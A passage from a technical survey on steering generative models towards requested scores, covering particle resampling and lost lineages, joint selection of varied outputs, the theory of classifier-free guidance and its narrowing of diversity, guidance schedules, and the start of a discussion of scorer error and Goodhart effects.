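In another test, Singhal and colleagues steered a second text model towards text to which GPT-2 assigns high probability. Distinct-2 fell from 0.83 to 0.74 with best-of-8 and to 0.73 with four particles, and the two methods reached almost the same perplexity. When they scored grammatical acceptability instead, distinct-2 stayed between 0.80 and 0.82 for both methods. Variety in this test therefore depended more on which property was scored than on the selection method. But they kept only the best particle from each run, so these figures don't measure how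 similar the particles within a run were.

### How the survivors come to share one ancestor

Suppose four particles each begin a different metaphor for time: a river, a thief, a wheel and a fire. The scorer always rates them equally. Resampling draws four times with replacement, and might pick the river twice, the thief once and the wheel once. The next round might pick the river three times and the thief once. The round after that then has a (3/4)⁴, or 32%, chance of picking only the river. If it does, all four final texts would continue the river opening, even though it never scored higher than the others.

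An opening that drops out can't come back, so after enough rounds all the particles are certain to descend from a single opening. Programs usually monitor the effective sample size, 1/Σwᵢ², where wᵢ is the weight of particle i, but this doesn't detect the loss of openings. It measures how evenly the weights are spread, and in this example it stays at its maximum of 4 throughout.

The example loses no diversity across separate runs, because each of the four openings is equally likely to be the last one left. A user who takes one output from each of a hundred runs still sees all four openings, but a user who takes all four outputs from one run may see only one. *Inference-Time Steering Across Scaffolds and Epitopes for Sample-Efficient De Novo Nanobody Design* (2026) found this pattern in the design of small antibody fragments, where steering narrowed the range of structures within a run while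 independent runs reached distinct structures.

Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Lineages Alive*, calculate the loss for any set of weights. If every particle has its own ancestor, the expected number of surviving ancestors after one round is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-(1-w_i)^N\big)$$

Multinomial resampling of 16 equally weighted particles keeps an average of 10.3 distinct ancestors, so one round removes about a third of them by chance alone. Unequal weights remove more on average.

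They then counted the survivors in two language models that fill in masked words block by block, using 16 particles and the model's own confidence as the score. The table gives their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Coverage is the share of problems where at least one of the 16 final answers is correct.

| Model | Resampling | Surviving ancestors | Distinct outputs | Coverage |
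|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 | Standard | 5.2 | 7.8 | 90.8% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | Bounded weights | 7.5 | 9.7 | 92.9% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | Bounded weights and floor | 10.0 | 11.3 | 94.2% |
| Dream-7B | Standard | 1.06 | 1.2 | 78.5% |
| Dream-7B | Bounded weights | 1.10 | 1.3 | 77.3% |
| Dream-7B | Bounded weights and floor | 4.4 | 5.4 | 89.9% |

With standard resampling, Dream-7B's 16 particles usually ended as copies of a single text, so most of the computation bought nothing.

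### Keeping more ancestors

The middle rows for each model use Chopthin, a resampling rule from 2016. Standard resampling makes all weights equal again, while Chopthin only requires the largest weight to be within a fixed multiple of the smallest, 5.83 in these tests. It splits the heaviest particles, leaves the middling ones unchanged and drops some of the lightest at random. It would keep all four openings in the metaphor example because their weights are already equal.

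Chopthin hardly helped Dream-7B, where most weights were too far below the largest. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore added a floor, which raises every weight to at least a sixteenth of the largest before resampling. The floor makes sampling somewhat less exact, since low-scoring particles then count for more than they should under the target distribution. Coverage rose in all twelve of their comparisons. When a reward model picked one answer, accuracy rose in eleven, but in six of the twelve the difference could be due to chance.

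Extra ancestors help only if the final selection can pick outputs descended from them. In their earlier work on ordinary language models, Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (*Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, 2026) found higher coverage with Chopthin in 13 of 15 settings. But a final draw in proportion to weight seldom picks the low-weight particles that Chopthin saves. The researchers instead merged identical texts and chose the answer given by the largest number of distinct texts. That suits mathematics, where one answer is right, but a user who wants ideas should see the different answers.

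Another remedy addresses overconfident early scores. In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often overrate unfinished solutions, so resampling narrows to a few of them too soon. Their method flattens the weights during the first half of generation whenever the effective sample size drops to half its maximum or less. For a small Qwen model, accuracy on a harder set of mathematics problems rose from 60.2% to 66.4%, while accuracy on GSM8K didn't change. Each test used 128 problems, so the gain is eight problems.

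Resampling less often also helps, because copies need time to diverge before a scorer can usefully compare them. Singhal and colleagues resampled their image particles at only a few of 100 steps, since one step changes an image very little. *iADD* (2026) resamples at three steps for the same reason.

The strength and form of the weighting also affect diversity. In *Controllable protein design with particle-based Feynman-Kac steering* (2025), stronger selection favours high-reward designs but makes the particles less diverse. Singhal and colleagues found that weighting particles by their best score so far, instead of by their latest improvement, gave images that followed the prompt better but could be less varied. *iADD* uses the best-score form, citing an earlier report that it preserves diversity better. Singhal and colleagues judged variety from sample images and *iADD* cites no figures,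 so it is still unclear which form preserves diversity better.

A program can also track ancestry directly. *Ancestry Tree Clustering for Particle Filter Diversity Maintenance* (2025) groups particles by their place in the family tree and favours those from small branches.

### Choosing a varied set

To reward variety directly, Parmar, Patashnik and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Group Inference for Diverse and High-Quality Generation*, choose the whole set at once. From M candidates they pick the K that maximise

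$$\sum_{i} u_i + \lambda \sum_{i<j} b_{ij}$$

where uᵢ is the quality of image i, bᵢⱼ is the distance between images i and j, and λ sets how much difference counts.

For example, suppose we want to choose two of three metaphors for time. Two compare it to a river and score 0.90 and 0.88, and the third compares it to a thief and scores 0.80. The distance is 0.1 between the two river metaphors and 0.6 between either of them and the thief metaphor. If a pair's total is the sum of its scores plus λ times the distance between them, the two river metaphors have the highest total when λ is below 0.16, and the better river metaphor and the thief metaphor have the highest total when λ is above 0.16. Choosing outputs jointly can therefore correct an imbalance that exact conditioning would preserve. However, it no longer samples from the score-conditional distribution, because it deliberately favours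 unusual outputs. It may also accept a poor output for being different, so a safety requirement should be a cut-off applied before the choice, not a term in the total.

Their progressive pruning saves computation by dropping candidates while the images are still forming. With 64 candidates, 20 steps and half of the candidates dropped at each step until four remain, the model runs 184 times instead of 1,280. Generating only four images from the start would take 80 runs. Scores of the unfinished images correlate with the final scores at above 0.7 after five steps, so cuts in the first four steps rely on rough estimates.

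Raters compared sets of four images from this method with sets from other diversity methods. On the image model FLUX.1 Dev, they found this method's sets more varied in 81% of comparisons with a method that pushes images apart during sampling, but in only 53% of comparisons with one that limits guidance to part of sampling. In *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026) report competitive diversity in a fraction of the time. Their method spreads out the model's internal features and uses no external scorer.

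For the prompt "a giant neon rose", selecting with a colour-based distance gave blue, orange and pink roses, while selecting with a distance based on image content gave different poses and camera angles. Like the tilt, selection is limited to outputs the base model can produce. When Parmar and colleagues asked for a photo of a Ferrari, every candidate was red, so the chosen set varied only in pose.

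### When to select and when to train

Selection is the better choice when the requested score is common. If 95% of a model's replies pass a safety check, rejection sampling needs an average of about 1.05 draws per accepted reply, so training a conditional model would save almost no computation. If only 1% pass, it needs an average of 100 draws, and training a conditional model soon saves more computation than it uses if many people use the model. Selection also works well when the scorer changes often, because the model doesn't have to be retrained for each new scorer.

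Rejection sampling is safer than best-of-n for enforcing a firm safety limit, because best-of-n returns an output even when every draw is unsafe. If half of the outputs for a prompt are unsafe, best-of-4 returns an unsafe one about 6% of the time. Particle methods are most useful when the desired scores are rare and a scorer can predict them from unfinished outputs. Taking one output from each of several independent particle runs gives more varied outputs than taking several from one run, but it uses several times the compute.

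A developer can also combine the two approaches by drawing from a conditional model and rejecting the outputs that miss the target. If 60% of the model's outputs meet the target, each accepted output takes about 1.7 draws on average. Every accepted output has the requested score, but rejection can't restore variety that the conditional model failed to learn.

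## Guidance that strengthens the condition during sampling

Selection wastes computation on outputs it discards. Guidance avoids this by exaggerating the effect of the condition at every sampling step. Most image generators use guidance because it makes images sharper and closer to the prompt. But it also makes images for the same prompt more alike, and strong guidance oversaturates their colours.

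### From one denoising step to guidance

At each step, a diffusion model takes a noisy image x_t and estimates the gradient ∇log p(x_t), which is the direction to change the image so that it becomes more probable among images with that much noise. The sampler moves the image a little in that direction as it reduces the noise. The diffusion literature calls this gradient the score function, but it is unrelated to a scorer's safety or quality score.

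If the user requests a score s, Bayes' rule splits the gradient into two parts:

$$\nabla\log p(x_t \mid s) = \nabla\log p(x_t) + \nabla\log p(s \mid x_t)$$

The last term points towards images that are more likely to end up with the requested score. Classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, computes this term with a separate classifier trained on noisy images and multiplies the term by a strength. *Emergence of Distortions in High-Dimensional Guided Diffusion Models* (Ventura, Achilli and colleagues, 2026) points out that this requires a second network and an extra gradient calculation at every step, and that the classifier's errors affect the image.

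Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in 2022, gets the same term from the generator. Developers train one network to work both with and without the condition. By Bayes' rule, the difference between its two estimates is ∇log p(s | x_t), so the sampler can amplify the condition by extrapolating:

$$(1+\omega)\,\nabla\log p(x_t \mid s) \;-\; \omega\,\nabla\log p(x_t)$$

With ω = 0, the sampler uses only the conditional estimate. Many papers use the guidance scale γ = 1 + ω, so γ = 1 means no guidance. In a flow model, the same formula combines velocities.

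Suppose an output is a single number. The base distribution is N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and outputs with the requested score follow N(1, 0.5). Adding noise with variance 1 turns these into N(0, 2) and N(1, 1.5). At a noisy value of 2, the unconditional gradient is −1 and the conditional gradient is −0.67, so either gradient alone would lower the value. With ω = 3, the guided gradient is 4 × (−0.67) + 3 = 0.33, which moves the value further above the conditional mean of 1.

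Dufour and colleagues use a version for scores in MIRO. It replaces the unconditional estimate with an estimate for a low score:

$$\hat v = (1+\omega)\,v(x_t,\text{high}) - \omega\,v(x_t,\text{low})$$

By default, "high" and "low" mean the top and bottom bins for all seven rewards, but users can choose other targets.

Guidance has also made language models follow prompts more closely, according to earlier work cited in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). A model trained with "good" and "bad" control tokens could combine the two log-probabilities of each next token in the same way. Suppose the probabilities of "kind", "fair" and "vile" are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 after the "good" token, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 after the "bad" token. With ω = 1, the combined probabilities are 0.86, 0.14 and 0.01, and the entropy falls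 from 1.36 bits after the "good" token to 0.63. Guidance nearly removes "vile", but it also cuts the probability of "fair" by two thirds, even though "fair" is equally common in good and bad text.

### The density that guidance is meant to sample

If we apply the extrapolation to finished outputs, it is the gradient of the logarithm of a product density:

$$\frac{p(x \mid s)^{1+\omega}}{p(x)^{\omega}} \;\propto\; p(x)\,p(s \mid x)^{1+\omega}$$

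This is an exponential tilt with log p(s | x) in place of the score and a strength of 1 + ω. For N(0, 1) and N(1, 0.5), the product is another normal distribution, with

$$\text{mean} = \frac{2(1+\omega)}{2+\omega}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{2+\omega}$$

The mean rises from 1 at ω = 0 to 1.6 at ω = 3 and 1.78 at ω = 7, while the variance falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and then 0.11.

The two distributions fit a case where a rater reports the output's value plus an error with variance 1, and the report is 2. The density at ω = 7 is narrower because it is the one we would get if eight independent raters had all reported 2. Guidance therefore has the same effect as much more evidence for the condition than the user supplied.

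With a deterministic scorer, p(s | x) is either 1 or 0, so raising it to a higher power doesn't narrow the product density. In the six-output example, if the request is for at least 0.8, C, D, E and F keep the same probabilities whatever the value of ω. Any further loss of variety must come from the sampler or from errors in the network.

For MIRO's formula, Dufour and colleagues give the density as

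$$p_\omega(x) \;\propto\; p(x \mid \text{high})\left(\frac{p(\text{high} \mid x)}{p(\text{low} \mid x)}\right)^{\omega}$$

If the scorer is deterministic, the denominator of this ratio is zero for finished images in the top bin, because they have no chance of being in the bottom bin. The ratio is defined only while the image is noisy enough to leave its score uncertain.

The low-score reference also changes the balance between variety and realism. If high-scoring outputs follow N(1, 0.5) and low-scoring ones follow N(−1, 0.5), the guided density is N(1 + 2ω, 0.5). Its variance stays the same, but at ω = 3 its mean is 7, seven standard deviations above the base distribution's mean, where the network would have no training examples. If the low-scoring outputs vary more than the high-scoring ones, guidance also narrows the density. If they vary less, strong guidance can give a formula that no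 longer defines a probability distribution. When their variance is 0.25, this happens from ω = 1.

### Why the sampler misses that density

Guidance combines gradients from noisy distributions, but adding noise to two distributions and then multiplying them gives a different result from multiplying them first and then adding noise. Pfrommer and colleagues credit Du and colleagues with first pointing this out in 2023. In the example with ω = 3, the product density has a variance of 0.2, so adding noise with variance 1 should raise it to 1.2. The guided gradient at that noise level instead belongs to a distribution with a variance of 0.86. The sampler makes such errors at every step, and they accumulate.

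The result also depends on the sampler. A deterministic sampler uses randomness only for the starting noise, while a stochastic one adds fresh noise at each step. The table gives exact results for N(0, 1) and N(1, 0.5), assuming perfect gradients, very small steps and a start from almost pure noise.

| ω | Product density: mean, variance | Stochastic sampler: mean, variance | Deterministic sampler: mean, variance |
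|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.60, 0.20 | 1.88, 0.14 | 2.22, 0.06 |
| 7 | 1.78, 0.11 | 1.99, 0.07 | 2.39, 0.004 |

Both samplers narrow the outputs more than the product density does. At ω = 7, the deterministic sampler leaves less than 1% of the original conditional variance.

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive the exact distribution for deterministic sampling. With q for the base distribution, p for the conditional one and γ = 1 + ω, it is

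$$\hat r(x) \;\propto\; p(x)^{\gamma}\,q(x)^{1-\gamma}\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\,\gamma(\gamma-1)\int g^2(t)\,\big\|\nabla\log p_t-\nabla\log q_t\big\|^2\,dt\Big)$$

The integral follows the path that led to x, and g(t) sets how quickly the process adds noise. The exponential factor lowers the probability of outputs whose paths went through regions where the conditional and unconditional gradients differ strongly. In the one-number example, the two gradients are equal at 2 for finished outputs and at higher values for noisy ones. The factor therefore gives more weight to paths near those values, which explains the extra narrowing and why the mean exceeds 2. Jiang and Ma confirmed their formula on a toy model with known gradients.

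If the difference between the gradients is the same everywhere, the factor has no effect and the sampler reaches the product density, as in the example where high- and low-scoring outputs have equal variances. The difference generally varies, so Dufour and colleagues' theorem that MIRO's guidance samples the tilted density is best read as an idealisation.

This also explains how guidance can reduce variety when the scorer is deterministic. A finished image either has the requested score or doesn't, but a noisy image could still end up with or without it. Guidance pushes the noisy image towards regions where the requested score is more certain, so some acceptable images become rarer than they should be. According to Pfrommer and colleagues, Chidambaram and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for simple mixtures with sharp boundaries, stronger guidance pushes outputs to the edge of the conditional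 distribution and away from its most probable points.

### Four accounts of the lost variety

The one-number example has a single peak, so it can't show how guidance affects the balance between several kinds of image. In *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) model the outputs for one prompt as several Gaussian clusters and the unconditional outputs as a single broad Gaussian. They divide sampling into three stages.

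Suppose 70% of the images for a bathroom prompt should have a large window and 30% should have none. At first, heavy noise hides the layout, and the conditional gradient points towards the average of the two kinds, which is closer to the windowed one. Guidance strengthens this pull and moves the image towards γ times the average. In the middle stage, the layout emerges and each image settles on one kind. Jin and colleagues prove for two clusters that, at any guidance scale, some noisy images will still lead to the rarer kind. But few samples reach those noisy images, because the early pull has already moved most of them towards the windowed kind. In the last stage, guidance pulls images of the same kind closer together, so details such as texture vary less.

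Their experiments support this account, but the data are limited. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", strong guidance in the early steps mostly produced layouts with large windows and cool colours, while weak early guidance produced more varied rooms. To test the last stage, they added small disturbances to half-finished images of a futuristic city. The mean squared difference between the finished images was 0.0025 with strong late guidance and 0.0103 with weak guidance throughout.

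Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance*. In their main model, the unconditional distribution has two well-separated clusters and the condition selects one of them. At some point as the noise falls, each image's cluster becomes fixed. Before this point, guidance moves the image towards the right cluster faster. Afterwards, the noisy image already shows which cluster it belongs to, so the conditional and unconditional gradients are nearly equal and guidance has almost no effect. With enough dimensions, the remaining steps also erase the effect of the earlier guidance, and the guided sampler produces the correct conditional distribution.

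In the paper's simulation with 200 dimensions, the spread along the line between the clusters stayed at 1.00 for ω = 1.5 and ω = 20. With five dimensions, it fell to 0.85 and 0.83, respectively. The mean also overshoots the correct value by a relative amount on the order of 1/√d in d dimensions.

Ventura and colleagues extend this analysis to many classes, each with its own cluster. The distortion still disappears in high dimensions if the number of classes grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the number grows exponentially, some distortion remains, because the clusters separate too late for the remaining steps to correct it. They also find that when outputs and continuous conditions follow a joint normal distribution, guidance shifts the mean outwards and shrinks the variance in any number of dimensions.

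Ventura and colleagues argue that text prompts belong with the exponential case, because a prompt can combine three to five of roughly a thousand concepts. But this depends on how we count dimensions. Five choices from a thousand concepts give about 10¹⁵ combinations, whose natural logarithm is 34.5. Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on arrays of 16,384 numbers, so the logarithm per dimension is only 0.002, and they find that distortion is weak when this ratio is small. But if real images vary in only about 50 independent directions, the ratio is 0.7. We therefore can't predict from the theory alone how much distortion to expect from a particular image model.

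Pfrommer and colleagues, like Jin and colleagues, assume that the conditional distribution has several clusters and the unconditional distribution is a single Gaussian. They also assume that every cluster has the same shape as the unconditional Gaussian and lies at the same distance from its mean. These assumptions let them derive the guided distribution exactly. Guidance moves each cluster centre γ times as far from the unconditional mean and multiplies the clusters' covariance by γ. It then reweights the result in favour of images near the one the sampler would produce if it started from zero instead of random noise.

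Even very strong guidance can't collapse all images to a single point, because the reweighting is never sharper than a bell curve with γ/(γ − 1) times the variance of the original clusters. That factor is always above 1. It is 2 at γ = 2 and 1.14 at γ = 8.

To test the predicted direction, Pfrommer and colleagues chose text prompts for which the image model FLUX-Klein-9B, without guidance, produced two kinds of image about equally often, such as a subject facing left or right. They drew 512 images at each guidance scale. Starting from zero noise often gave broken images, so they approximated the zero-noise image by starting from random noise with its coarse structure removed. The share of images of the same kind as the zero-noise image grew with guidance, but some images of the other kind remained even at high scales. They also found the predicted shifts in models conditioned on ImageNet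 classes, the object categories of a standard image collection.

### Whether the accounts conflict

The table compares the main assumptions. All four accounts assume perfect gradients.

| Account | Outputs under the condition | Outputs without it | Predicted effect on variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Several clusters, each narrower than the unconditional distribution | One Gaussian | Rarer kinds of image become rarer still, and each kind varies less |
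| Pavasovic and colleagues | One cluster | Two well-separated clusters | Narrowing that disappears in high dimensions |
| Ventura and colleagues | One cluster, or one Gaussian for a continuous condition | Many clusters, or one Gaussian | Narrowing that persists with exponentially many classes or continuous conditions |
| Pfrommer and colleagues | Several clusters, each as wide as the unconditional distribution | One Gaussian | A pull towards the zero-noise image, with a limit |

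The theorems are compatible because they describe different situations. Pavasovic and colleagues' main result applies when the condition selects a single cluster, so it doesn't show that guidance preserves every kind of image when a prompt allows several. The results on rarer kinds of image and on the zero-noise image are also compatible. A sampler that starts from zero first moves towards the weighted average of the clusters, which matches the early pull that Jin and colleagues expect.

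Another apparent conflict comes from different assumptions about width. Jin and colleagues find that guidance shrinks each cluster, whereas Pfrommer and colleagues find that it first widens the clusters and then concentrates the result. Shrinkage like that in the one-number example occurs because the conditional distribution is narrower than the unconditional one. Pfrommer and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the two distributions are equally wide, and they acknowledge that that assumption is unrealistic.

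The researchers disagree about which situation resembles real image generation. Pavasovic and colleagues consider their two-cluster model a good basis for text prompts as well, while Ventura and colleagues think there are too many possible prompts for that. Pfrommer and colleagues argue that the unconditional distribution should be the simpler one, because real unconditional models produce poor images. *Towards Understanding the Mechanisms of Classifier-Free Guidance* (Li, Wang and Qu, 2025) describes guidance in a way that doesn't depend on the number of clusters. In a simplified linear model, guidance shifts images towards the class average, strengthens features specific to the class and weakens generic ones. Real models behaved similarly except at low noise levels.

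None of these theories explains why guidance improves images. With perfect gradients, the conditional model would already produce the right distribution, and guidance could only distort it. Pavasovic and colleagues suspect that guidance helps by correcting the errors of real networks. If so, better networks would need less guidance and lose less variety.

### Changing the strength over time

The simplest remedy replaces the constant ω with a schedule ω(t). For example, interval guidance applies guidance only during part of sampling. This makes sense because the difference between the conditional and unconditional gradients is largest in the middle of sampling, as Pavasovic and colleagues observed in simulations, in a class-conditional model and in a text-to-image model.

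Jin and colleagues used text prompts and ten sampling steps to test a smooth guidance schedule that is weak at the start, strong in the middle and weak at the end. Their main measures were ImageReward, which predicts human preference, and FID, the distance between the feature distributions of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and it reflects both quality and variety. At a guidance scale of γ = 9, constant guidance had an ImageReward of 0.22 and an FID of 39.0, compared with 0.72 and 28.4 for interval guidance and 0.93 and 30.3 for the smooth schedule. But this scale is a bad setting for constant guidance. When each method used its best scale for each measure, the smooth schedule's advantage over constant guidance was much smaller, with an ImageReward of 0.95 compared with 0.89 and an FID of 27.7 compared with 28.3. Jin and colleagues illustrated diversity with sample images,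 so these scores don't show how much variety the schedule restored.

Jiang and Ma derive a schedule from their formula for the guided distribution:

$$\gamma(t) = 1 + C(\bar\gamma-1)\,\frac{(1-\bar\alpha_t)\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{\beta(t)}$$

Here γ̄ is the chosen guidance scale, C is a constant, β(t) is the rate at which noise enters during training, and ᾱ_t falls from 1 for a clean image to 0 for pure noise. β(t) varies by a factor of about 100, so constant guidance gives far more weight to very noisy steps. Dividing by β(t) removes this imbalance. The factor √ᾱ_t gives more weight to steps where more of the image is visible, and 1 − ᾱ_t reduces guidance near the end of sampling, where small network errors have large effects.

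After the division, a step's total weight is proportional to (1 − ᾱ_t)√ᾱ_t, which is highest at ᾱ_t = 1/3, so the schedule also concentrates guidance in the middle of sampling. Jiang and Ma report a better trade-off between diversity and fidelity on three versions of Stable Diffusion, and less saturation at high guidance scales. On two of them, the schedule reached the same quality in fewer steps.

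Ventura and colleagues instead propose strong guidance early and negative guidance late. A negative ω gives the condition less weight than the conditional model does, which widens the distribution again. In their theory, this schedule can make both the classes more distinct and the outputs more varied. They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 text prompts and 20 images per prompt. Negative guidance during 50% to 70% of the steps gave more varied images than the usual schedules while matching the prompts about as well. They present the test as a demonstration and leave a full evaluation to later work.

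Ventura and colleagues' schedule conflicts with Jin and colleagues' advice to keep early guidance weak. In Ventura and colleagues' model, each class has only one cluster, so strong early guidance can't suppress a rarer kind of image within a class. Their test measured the average distance between images, which can rise even if one kind of image has become rare. For a prompt with several acceptable layouts, we would also need to count how many of them appear in the outputs.

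### Changing the difference or the condition

Pavasovic and colleagues propose power-law guidance, which multiplies the difference between the conditional and unconditional gradients by a power of its magnitude. This weakens guidance where the two gradients are nearly equal and their difference may be mostly error, and strengthens it where they clearly differ.

CADS adds noise to the encoded condition so that each image follows a slightly different version of the request. Bhat and colleagues point out that this can make images match the prompt less well. If the condition is a numerical score, the noise changes the requested score. For example, if a user asked for 8 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 lasted throughout sampling, about one request in six would be for less than 7.5. Some of the added variety would then come from images with the wrong score.

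The table uses Pavasovic and colleagues' measurements to compare these methods with interval guidance and a varying schedule. The class model generates images of ImageNet categories, and the text model generates images from captions. Higher precision and recall are better, and recall measures variety more closely.

| Method | Class model: FID | Precision | Recall | Text model: FID | Precision | Recall |
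|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guidance | 2.29 | 0.751 | 0.582 | 5.20 | 0.629 | 0.594 |
| Varying schedule | 2.03 | 0.762 | 0.591 | 5.00 | 0.606 | 0.623 |
| Interval guidance | 1.87 | 0.760 | 0.598 | 5.00 | 0.609 | 0.602 |
| CADS | 1.60 | 0.792 | 0.619 | 4.91 | 0.633 | 0.613 |
| Power-law guidance | 1.93 | 0.780 | 0.631 | 4.81 | 0.621 | 0.619 |
| Power-law guidance and CADS | 1.52 | 0.770 | 0.622 | 4.71 | 0.640 | 0.624 |

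On the class model, all five alternatives to constant guidance improved both precision and recall. On the first text model, three of them improved recall but lowered precision. On the second text model, constant guidance had a recall of 0.569, and only the combination of power-law guidance and CADS did slightly better, at 0.573. The varying schedule, interval guidance, CADS alone and power-law guidance alone scored between 0.553 and 0.559. Methods that work for classes may therefore fail for text prompts. The table has no result without guidance, so it doesn't show how much of the lost variety any method recovered.

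### Changing the reference model

Guidance usually compares a conditional estimate with an unconditional one, but it can also compare a good model with a worse one. Autoguidance, which Karras and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the same condition to a strong model and to a weaker version of it, for example one with less training:

$$(1+\omega)\,v_{\text{strong}}(x_t, s) - \omega\,v_{\text{weak}}(x_t, s)$$

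Both models receive the same target score, so the difference between their predictions mainly reflects the weaker model's errors. In principle, guiding with this difference improves the image without exaggerating the requested score. If both models were perfect, the difference would be zero and this guidance would do nothing, whereas ordinary guidance would still distort the distribution.

Guidance by a weaker model may still reduce variety somewhat. Pfrommer and colleagues argue that their theory also covers this method. It predicts the same pull towards the zero-noise image, but only if the weak model's outputs form a single Gaussian with the same shape as each of the strong model's clusters, and those clusters all lie at the same distance from the Gaussian's centre. Real models are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly, so the prediction is tentative.

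### Spreading out the features of a batch

Unlike the methods so far, which treat each image separately, Bhat and colleagues generate several images together and push their internal features apart. At the network's second processing block, they measure how similar the images' features are and take 30 small optimisation steps to make them less similar. They do this only during the first fifth of sampling, when the layout forms. To prevent unrealistic features, they pass the result through the same block again and mix 40% of this corrected version with 60% of the uncorrected one.

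They tested the method on text prompts with FLUX.1-dev, generating eight images per prompt. The table gives the Vendi score and CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

| Method | Vendi score | CLIPScore | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 2.77 | 32.43 | 1.59 s |
| Interval guidance | 2.88 | 32.46 | 1.59 s |
| Particle guidance | 3.16 | 32.22 | 2.94 s |
| Feature dispersion | 3.57 | 32.05 | 1.70 s |
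| Selection of 8 images from 128 | 3.61 | 32.37 | 4.55 s |

Particle guidance pushes the noisy images apart instead of their features. Feature dispersion increased variety more than particle guidance and took less time, but its images matched the prompts slightly less well. Selection gave about the same variety as feature dispersion and a better match, but needed nearly three times as much computation. In a small study, 15 volunteers also found the images from feature dispersion more varied. Feature dispersion worked with other conditions too. When images had to match a depth map, the average distance between them rose from 0.43 to 0.52, while CLIPScore fell from 30.85 to 30.49.

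Interval guidance made almost no difference by these measures, but Parmar and colleagues' raters found its images almost as varied as selected sets. The two tests used different prompts and set sizes, and people may notice differences that the Vendi score doesn't capture. Interval guidance may therefore be better than the table suggests.

### Training guidance into the weights

Developers often train a second model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a guided model. The student runs faster because it needs only one estimate per step. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that the student also reproduces any bias that guidance introduced. If guidance changes an even split between left- and right-facing animals to nine to one, a student that copies the guided model perfectly will also produce nine to one, and turning off guidance afterwards won't restore the balance.

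A diversity reward could counteract this. During training, the student would generate several outputs for each prompt and receive a higher reward when they differ. It would still learn to copy the guided model, which would maintain quality. For images, the reward could be one minus the cosine similarity between two images' embeddings. But the student could also earn this reward by varying the colours of the same composition, so the embedding would have to capture the differences that users care about. The reward would also have to be balanced against the copying objective, since outputs unrelated to the prompt would differ the most.

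### Guidance on a numerical score

The measurements above are for conditioning on classes, text prompts, depth maps and reference images, so we can only infer how they apply to numerical scores. Yuan and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they steered Stable Diffusion towards a target reward, but they didn't measure how varied the outputs were.

Distortion is likely when the condition is a score, because the distributions for neighbouring scores overlap heavily. Images rated 7.9 and 8.1, for example, have much in common. Ventura and colleagues attribute the distortion to such overlap and find that the distortion persists with continuous conditions in any number of dimensions. Pavasovic and colleagues' reassuring result requires well-separated clusters, which neighbouring scores don't form.

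The distortion doesn't necessarily affect every feature. In the earlier dataset with 16 independent features, where the score is the first feature, the other 15 have the same distribution at every score. Their conditional and unconditional gradients are equal, so perfect guidance would leave them unchanged. But in real data, scores often correlate with features the user doesn't care about. If highly rated photographs tend to show sunsets, guidance will produce even more sunsets than the score-conditional distribution contains.

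Raising the target score can increase scores with less loss of diversity than raising the guidance scale. In the one-number example, a reported rating of 2 gives a conditional mean of 1, and product-density guidance with ω = 3 raises it to 1.6 while cutting the variance from 0.5 to 0.2. Requesting a rating of 3.2 without guidance also gives a mean of 1.6 but keeps the variance at 0.5. The training data contain fewer examples at the higher target, however, with about 7.9% of ratings above 2 and about 1.2% above 3.2. With a large dataset, a developer could therefore raise the target first and use guidance only if the outputs still miss it. Guided outputs are more consistent, which matters if every output has to reach a minimum quality.

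For safety, the high and low labels would be "harmless" and "harmful". On a prompt that can't lead to harmful outputs, the estimates for the two labels should be almost the same, so guidance should have little effect. But the harmful and harmless training examples may also differ in ways unrelated to safety. If most images labelled harmful were photographs, guidance could produce paintings in response to ordinary requests. A developer can check for this by comparing the variety of outputs with and without guidance on harmless prompts. Guidance also doesn't guarantee that an individual output is safe, so a strict limit still requires checking the finished output.

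## When the score misses or penalises part of what is wanted

A model conditioned perfectly on a score also reproduces the scorer's mistakes. Suppose 10% of a model's harmless answers to a prompt mention a religious minority, and a toxicity classifier passes 30% of these but 90% of the other harmless answers. If we condition exactly on a pass, the share of harmless answers that mention the minority falls from 10% to 3.6%. More data or a better sampler wouldn't restore the original share, because the model has already learned the correct distribution for a faulty score.

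### What a high score selects

We can write the measured score U as the true value V plus an error X. An output can get a high measured score because it is good, because the scorer overrates it, or both.

If the measured score is the sum of the true value V and an error X, which are independent and both follow N(0, 1), then outputs with a measured score of t have an average true value of t/2. The other half of the score is, on average, error. Requesting a higher score still gives better outputs on average, since raising the request from 2 to 4 raises the average true value from 1 to 2.

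This can fail when very large errors are fairly common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−cx) for every positive c. For example, a distribution is heavy-tailed if this chance falls as 1/x³, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme.

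Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what happens when we keep only outputs with U ≥ t and raise t without limit. The average true value returns to its level in the base distribution if three assumptions hold:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. The sum of two independent errors is then about twice as likely as one error to exceed a very high value.
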